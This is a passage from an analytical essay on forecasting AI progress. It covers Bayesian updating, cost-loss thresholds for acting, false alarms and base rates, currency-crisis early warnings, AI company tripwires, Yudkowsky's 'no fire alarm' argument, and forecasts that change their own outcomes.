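One forecast in the same survey was nearly reached within three weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* had similarly reported that benchmark results outpaced the near-term expectations of most participants in the panel's late 2025 survey.

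The forecast was reasonable, even though it looks like under-reaction. Doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 by the end of December, exactly what the experts predicted. They missed a sudden jump. If growth continued at the same rate from the new level, the horizon would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year. A forecaster who also shortened the doubling time because of this one result would be assuming that the jump marked a lasting increase in the growth rate.

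The opposite mistake is to read too much into a disappointing result, such as the SWE-bench Verified scores that fell short of forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI tested, so the shortfall may be partly due to chance. It suggests that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of the result.

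A long record can show which mistake someone tends to make. Forecasters who use all the evidence available cannot predict the direction of their own next revision. If their revisions keep going the same way, they are reacting too little. If they keep reversing, they are probably reacting too much. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, there is also a limit on how much a forecast should move in total. If it starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, then on average:

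sum of the squared changes = p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability, from the first forecast to the final answer, add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 20%, this is 0.16. A forecaster who twice rises from 20% to 50% and returns to 20% before the answer turns out to be no has a total of 4 × 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.40, two and a half times the expected amount. One such case could be bad luck, but an excess across many questions would suggest that the forecaster is overreacting to news.

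Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is harder to see in such a record because it often enters before any number does. An analyst who expects acceleration can call a high score proof of it and a low score a flaw in the test. Deciding beforehand what each result would mean makes this much harder. The decisions also have to fit together:

probability now = chance of the sign × probability if it appears + chance of no sign × probability if it does not

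Suppose an analyst gives the acceleration scenario a 45% probability and would raise it to 60% if a particular sign appeared. If the sign has a 40% chance of appearing and does not appear, the analyst must lower the probability to (0.45 − 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 35%, because staying at 45% would count only the evidence in favour of acceleration.

The same check can reveal errors before any sign arrives. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster who answered a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a 1% chance if AGI arrived by 2070. If one person gave both answers, their chance of AGI by 2070 could be at most 22.5%, because anything higher would push the overall risk above 0.225%. Group medians need not fit together so exactly, and the two questions defined extinction differently. But if an analyst's own answers imply a chance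 of AGI that the analyst doesn't believe, at least one of the analyst's estimates must be wrong.

Regular reviews reduce the temptation to react to every announcement. Lifland and colleagues intend to update their forecasts regularly, though other work delayed the second-quarter update of 2026 until August. A review is most useful if the analyst has already written down, with a date, the probability they would give a scenario after each possible reading of an indicator. When the reading arrives, they can still choose a different probability, but they should record what they have learned since writing down the original that justifies the change.

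## Thresholds, false alarms and the effects of acting

An analyst who has written down how each reading would change a probability must still decide how high the probability has to be before anyone should act. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this. Suppose an event would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent it. Someone who does nothing can expect to lose p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whether or not the event happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C:

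act if p > C / L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. In that case, one should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%, even if the event probably won't happen.

Because C/L differs between actions, the same forecast can justify some but not others. The table uses invented figures to apply the rule to a labour ministry that fears sudden, widespread job losses.

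| Action | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect monthly data on dismissals | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Pass a wage-insurance law and build the payment system | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Pay workers in exposed jobs before any layoffs | 300 | 500 | 60% |

At a probability of 15%, the ministry should take the first two steps but not the third. L is only the loss the action would prevent, so if wage insurance prevented only half the loss the ministry hoped it would, its threshold would rise to 20% and the ministry should wait.

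The rule also assumes that the ministry must act now or not at all. If it could wait for an unmistakable sign and then set up the scheme in a hurry for 40, waiting would cost 0.15 × 40 = 6 on average, compared with 20 for acting now. But if the response time is longer than the warning, waiting would cost 0.15 × 200 = 30 on average, because the scheme would come too late to prevent the loss.

The threshold C/L is harder to use for catastrophes, because a large enough L makes it so small that almost any precaution seems justified. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to planning only for short timelines. They point to easily overlooked drawbacks, such as rules that favour large companies over start-ups, or research that nobody begins. Whether a precaution is justified can also depend on small probabilities that people estimate very differently. A precaution with a threshold of 1% would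 be worth taking on the worried experts' average estimate of extinction risk in the conditional-trees study (17%), but not on the superforecasters' (0.25%).

### Base rates and false alarms

A test can be right about most systems and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a government tests 1,000 AI systems for a dangerous ability that 20 of them have. The test raises an alarm for 90% of the systems that have the ability and for 10% of those that don't. That produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of the alarms are correct.

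| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Catches every dangerous system | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| False positives cut from 10% to 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Ability ten times as common | 180 | 80 | 69% |

When dangerous systems are rare, reducing false positives helps far more than catching the last few dangerous systems. The original test is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability that a system is dangerous from 2% to 16%. If a closer examination costs less than 16% of the loss it would prevent, the government should examine every system that sets off the alarm.

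In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the same reasoning to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to the flock, and that a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The threshold is a 10% chance of a wolf ($60 / $600), so the boy should shout even when he is 90% sure there is no wolf. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false without anyone having made a mistake, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

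If people respond less after false alarms, the best threshold for a public warning can be higher than C/L. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who respond to warnings equals the threshold t. If the precaution costs almost nothing, warnings prevent a share t × (1 − t²) of the losses. With a threshold of 10%, they prevent only about 10% of losses, because only 10% of people respond. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents about 38%. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

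The gain is much smaller for extreme events, because forecasts rarely reach such high probabilities. For rare events and a public with little patience for false alarms, raising the threshold cut the average cost by less than 5%. Nobody knows exactly how compliance falls as false alarms increase. Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to publish the probability itself, so that forecasting stays separate from deciding. This would suit AI well, since a hospital, a defence ministry and an AI company have very different costs and losses, so a single public alarm level would be wrong for most of them.

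### Thresholds for currency crises

Economists have tried to set warning thresholds from data on currency crises, in which a country's currency suddenly collapses or its central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo, 1998) treats an indicator that passes its threshold as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. Each month of past data falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the indicator gave a signal and whether a crisis followed within 24 months.

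| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

For each indicator, they chose the threshold with the lowest ratio of noise to signal:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 0.25 means the signal is four times as likely before a crisis as at other times, and a ratio of 1 means the signal is useless. The threshold is a percentile of a country's own figures, such as the one that marks off the highest 20% for credit growth. The percentile is the same for all countries, but the value it corresponds to differs. *Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) gives the example of a 30% fall in share prices, which may be ordinary in a small emerging market but a sign of serious trouble in an industrial country.

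A low noise-to-signal ratio does not guarantee a useful alarm. Suppose a strict threshold gives a signal in 10% of the months before crises and 1% of other months, while a loose one gives a signal in 60% and 12%. The strict threshold has the better ratio (0.1 compared with 0.2) but misses 90% of the months before crises. If 20 months in 100 precede a crisis, and a precaution that costs 1 prevents a loss of 10, the total cost is about 183 with the strict threshold and 102 with the loose one. *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* also reports that thresholds fitted to past crises shift as new data arrive. One of its remedies is to set the threshold beforehand from the policymaker's preferences alone, as the cost-loss rule does.

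In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how well someone using the method just before the Asian crises of 1997 would have predicted them. They fitted the thresholds to data up to April 1995, because nobody could yet know whether a crisis would follow later signals within 24 months. Output and share prices, two of the five indicators that Reinhart and colleagues had listed among the best, had noise-to-signal ratios above 1 in this sample. Berg and Pattillo then combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with less noise, and compared it with events from May 1995 to December 1997.

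| Alarm when the probability exceeds | Alarms | Right | False | Pre-crisis months caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 of 122 (4%) |
| 25% | 83 | 31 | 52 | 31 of 122 (25%) |

The alarms were better than guesses but not much help with decisions. At the 25% cutoff, a crisis followed 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of the months without one. The alarm therefore mattered only to governments with a cost-loss ratio between 24% and 37%. Those below that range should have taken precautions all the time, and those above it should never have taken them.

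Kaminsky judged the method more favourably. She studied 76 currency crises in 20 countries and found clear signs of distress in Asia as early as 18 months before the collapse. But the number of warning signals rose only slightly as a crisis approached, so the signals showed that a country was fragile but not when a crisis would come. This is consistent with Berg and Pattillo's results, in which the method's forecasts explained 28% of the differences in how severely countries suffered in 1997 but were much worse at predicting timing.

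Later evaluations were also mixed. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that an extended version of the system anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2004), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, evaluated models that International Monetary Fund staff had tracked since 1999. One long-range model beat both guesswork and private analysts, another had unclear results, and two short-range models from the private sector generally did badly. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested more than sixty possible causes of the 2008 global crisis and could not link most of the commonly cited ones to which countries suffered. They doubted that a system could predict the timing of crises when it was so hard to explain, even afterwards, which countries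 had suffered.

### Why AI has few cases to fit

AI forecasters have far less data than Kaminsky had. Nobody has yet observed AGI or a full takeoff, so cells A and C are empty for these outcomes and forecasters cannot calculate the noise-to-signal ratio. Their past records don't make up for the missing data. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

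A few cases would not help much either. Suppose one takeoff had occurred in each of three countries, and an analyst checked 20 worthless indicators, each with a 50% chance of giving a signal before any given takeoff. On average, 20 × 0.5³ = 2.5 of the indicators would have given a signal before all three, and the chance that at least one did would be 93%.

The analyst can still count false alarms. A threshold that would have given a signal in 2020, 2022 and 2024 with no takeoff afterwards is probably too low, although an indicator with a long lead may need more time. Smaller outcomes are more common, so an agency could record how often a dangerous ability found in tests leads to real attacks, or how often a capable new model precedes a fall in hiring. For the largest outcomes, analysts will have to base thresholds mainly on the downsides of acting and on an argument about causes.

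### Triggers and tripwires

A tripwire commits an organisation to a specified response when an indicator reaches a set value, while a trigger commits it only to reassess its plans. AI companies' capability thresholds are closer to tripwires. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises particular safeguards once a model has it.

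The case for tripwires is that judgement gets worse as the decision approaches. A company with a finished model has spent the money, has customers waiting, and may have a competitor only weeks behind. Its managers have a strong incentive to see an alarming test result as ambiguous. A promise made two years earlier, when nobody knew which model it would affect, is less open to this bias. An automatic response also saves the time a committee would need to decide, and outsiders can check whether the company did what it promised.

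Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic tripwires for governments. AI systems have passed professional examinations, saturated difficult benchmarks and reached huge numbers of users, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

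The history of ignored milestones is weak evidence against tripwires, because no government had promised to do anything when an AI system passed a law exam. A better reason for caution is that thresholds are hard to specify. Sarma and colleagues, for example, suggest that planners revise assumptions of slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if more than half of AI research is substantially automated. METR's tasks are too short to test for multi-week projects, and people could argue for months about whether AI that writes most of a company's code has automated half of its research.

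Such vagueness matters less for a trigger than for a tripwire, because an unnecessary review does little harm. Suppose a review does 1 unit of harm, halting a major AI project does 200, and either could prevent 1,000. The review is then justified if the alarm has more than a 0.1% chance of being right, and the halt if it has more than a 20% chance. An alarm that is right 16% of the time therefore justifies the review but not the halt. Automatic responses still make sense when delay would be dangerous and the response does little harm and can be reversed, such as holding back a new model for two weeks while outside evaluators check a worrying result.

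Triggers can also fail if the review never happens or if everyone at it agrees to wait. An organisation can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who must meet, by what date, and which measures take effect if they cannot agree.

### Company commitments by late 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The organisers of a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

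OpenAI has declared a threshold crossed, rating GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute considers that its December test supports the rating. GPT-6.2 Astra is on the market despite the rating, but the institute tested the model with its safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from its safety framework, so the framework had no threshold for that ability.

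The limits on AI ability that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would depend on an agreement between companies. Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month, but the call sets no common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

Two companies are a small sample, but their record suggests that a promise to rate models is easier to keep than a promise to stop while competitors continue. This gives some support to both sides of the argument about tripwires. The thresholds did not lead to pauses, which is consistent with RAND's caution. But competition is a likely reason for a company to abandon a pause commitment, and tripwires are supposed to withstand that pressure. The response is not automatic if a company can rewrite its own tripwire,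 so a regulator or a binding agreement with other companies would have to enforce it.

### The fire-alarm argument

Triggers and tripwires both depend on people accepting that a threshold matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no sign of AGI would ever win such acceptance in time. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The argument has six main premises:

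1. A fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but it doesn't tell people that everyone else has noticed.
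2. Major technologies can look distant even to the people about to build them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.
3. Progress depends on the people who know the most. Everyone else's sense of how hard the problem is reveals little about the date.
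4. Research tools keep improving, but work at the frontier always feels difficult, because companies don't pay experts to do what has become easy. Researchers who wait until their work feels easy will therefore get no warning.
5. Confident claims that AGI is far away seldom rest on a model of progress. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered, and tentatively.
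6. People can explain away any milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought.

Yudkowsky concludes that nothing short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that it is close, so people who wait for agreement will act too late. He adds that institutions which ignore a distant danger are unlikely to become competent when they see a nearer one.

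A reader of the essay supports the second premise with an example. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If a breakthrough is similarly unpredictable, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will say it is far away until it happens.

Some technical progress is easier to predict, though. Russell and Norvig's line through the ratings of chess programs gave the right year for the 1997 victory. Yudkowsky also concedes that many people who said "fifty years" were correct, so his two stories show that experts can be badly wrong but not how often.

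Part of the evidence for the fifth premise also has another possible explanation. In a survey of AI researchers, one group gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every *occupation*, while another gave 44 years until they could do every *task*. Yudkowsky thinks the gap arose because people gave socially desirable answers to a question they cannot answer. But the first group had just answered questions about several individual occupations. As one reader suggests, they may have wanted their date for all occupations to be later than the dates they had already given.

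Another reader's reply is the most practical. People react to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so institutions could choose a somewhat arbitrary milestone and practise responding to it. The milestone would serve as the alarm that Yudkowsky says will not arise naturally. It would make a response normal without having to prove that AGI was near. Company thresholds were a similar attempt, and Anthropic's decision in February suggests that practice is not enough when responding requires a large sacrifice.

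Events since 2017 fit some of the predictions in Yudkowsky's essay better than others. He expected sceptics to keep pointing out that AI could not hold a sensible conversation or write computer science papers. AI now does both and has solved long-open mathematical problems, but people still disagree about how close AGI is. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, while Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

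The social barrier has weakened much more than he expected. He thought that, until AGI was very near, people would struggle even to suggest it was ten years away without seeming foolish. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction, and short timelines are now a normal subject for government reports. Either AGI is very near, as the essay would imply, or the essay was wrong about how long embarrassment would keep people quiet.

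Yudkowsky's conclusion about agreement cannot be fully tested before AGI exists, but a decision-maker can use the cost-loss rule without settling it. A ministry whose threshold is 10% can act when it estimates the probability at 15%, even while most experts still disagree. To check whether hesitation is about evidence, Yudkowsky suggests imagining that everyone else accepted the same probability and thought it right to act. If acting then feels much easier, the obstacle was social. He also thinks anyone who prefers to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when to start. A list of triggers with planned responses would be such a schedule.

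### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. The best-known example of a forecast influencing the technology it describes is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the US semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around Moore's law in the 1990s. Companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The trend was a good predictor partly because people used it as a target.

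AI forecasts can influence the progress they predict. A prediction of rapid progress attracts money and talented staff, which may speed progress up, while a prediction of a plateau can discourage investors. If a company sets its research goals by METR's trend line, later points on the line will partly reflect those goals, and the measure may then become less informative through Goodhart's law. But shared expectations can also help governments and companies coordinate safety research and new infrastructure.

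Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments or lenders might respond to a warning and prevent the currency crisis, so a successful system could stop working after publication. Policymakers are also most likely to watch the indicators that gave the clearest signs before the last crisis, so the next one may come from somewhere else. Acting on an indicator can also cause a crisis that might not have occurred, if investors who are all watching the same figure sell when it worsens.

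Successful prevention can make a good indicator look useless. Suppose a system gives warnings in 100 of 1,000 cases. If nobody responded, disaster would follow in 60 of the 100 cases with a warning and 45 of the 900 without.

| Response to warnings | Disasters after a warning | Disasters without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% |
| Prevents 80% of disasters | 12% | 5% |
| Prevents 95% of disasters | 3% | 5% |

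Anyone who looked only at the results in the last row would conclude that warnings were a sign of safety. They might then abolish the system, and the disasters would return.

A single large event is even harder to learn from. Suppose an analyst put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% without new safeguards and 5% with them, while a sceptic put it at 5% without them and 4% with them. The government introduces the safeguards and no catastrophe follows. The analyst gave this result a 95% chance and the sceptic 96%, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.99. The result therefore barely helps to decide whether the safeguards prevented a disaster, as the analyst will say, or wasted money, as the sceptic will.

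Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by giving two probabilities, one if nobody responds and another if a named response takes place. Sarma and colleagues recommend these conditional forecasts because such forecasts also show decision-makers what an action would achieve. Each warning also needs a record of how people responded, so that analysts can later compare cases with a strong response, a weak response and no response.

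It also helps to grade an indicator against something that the response to it does not change. If a company blocks dangerous requests after a worrying test, a lack of attacks does not show whether the test was right. Evaluators can instead measure the same ability in another way with the safeguards off, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6.2 Astra.
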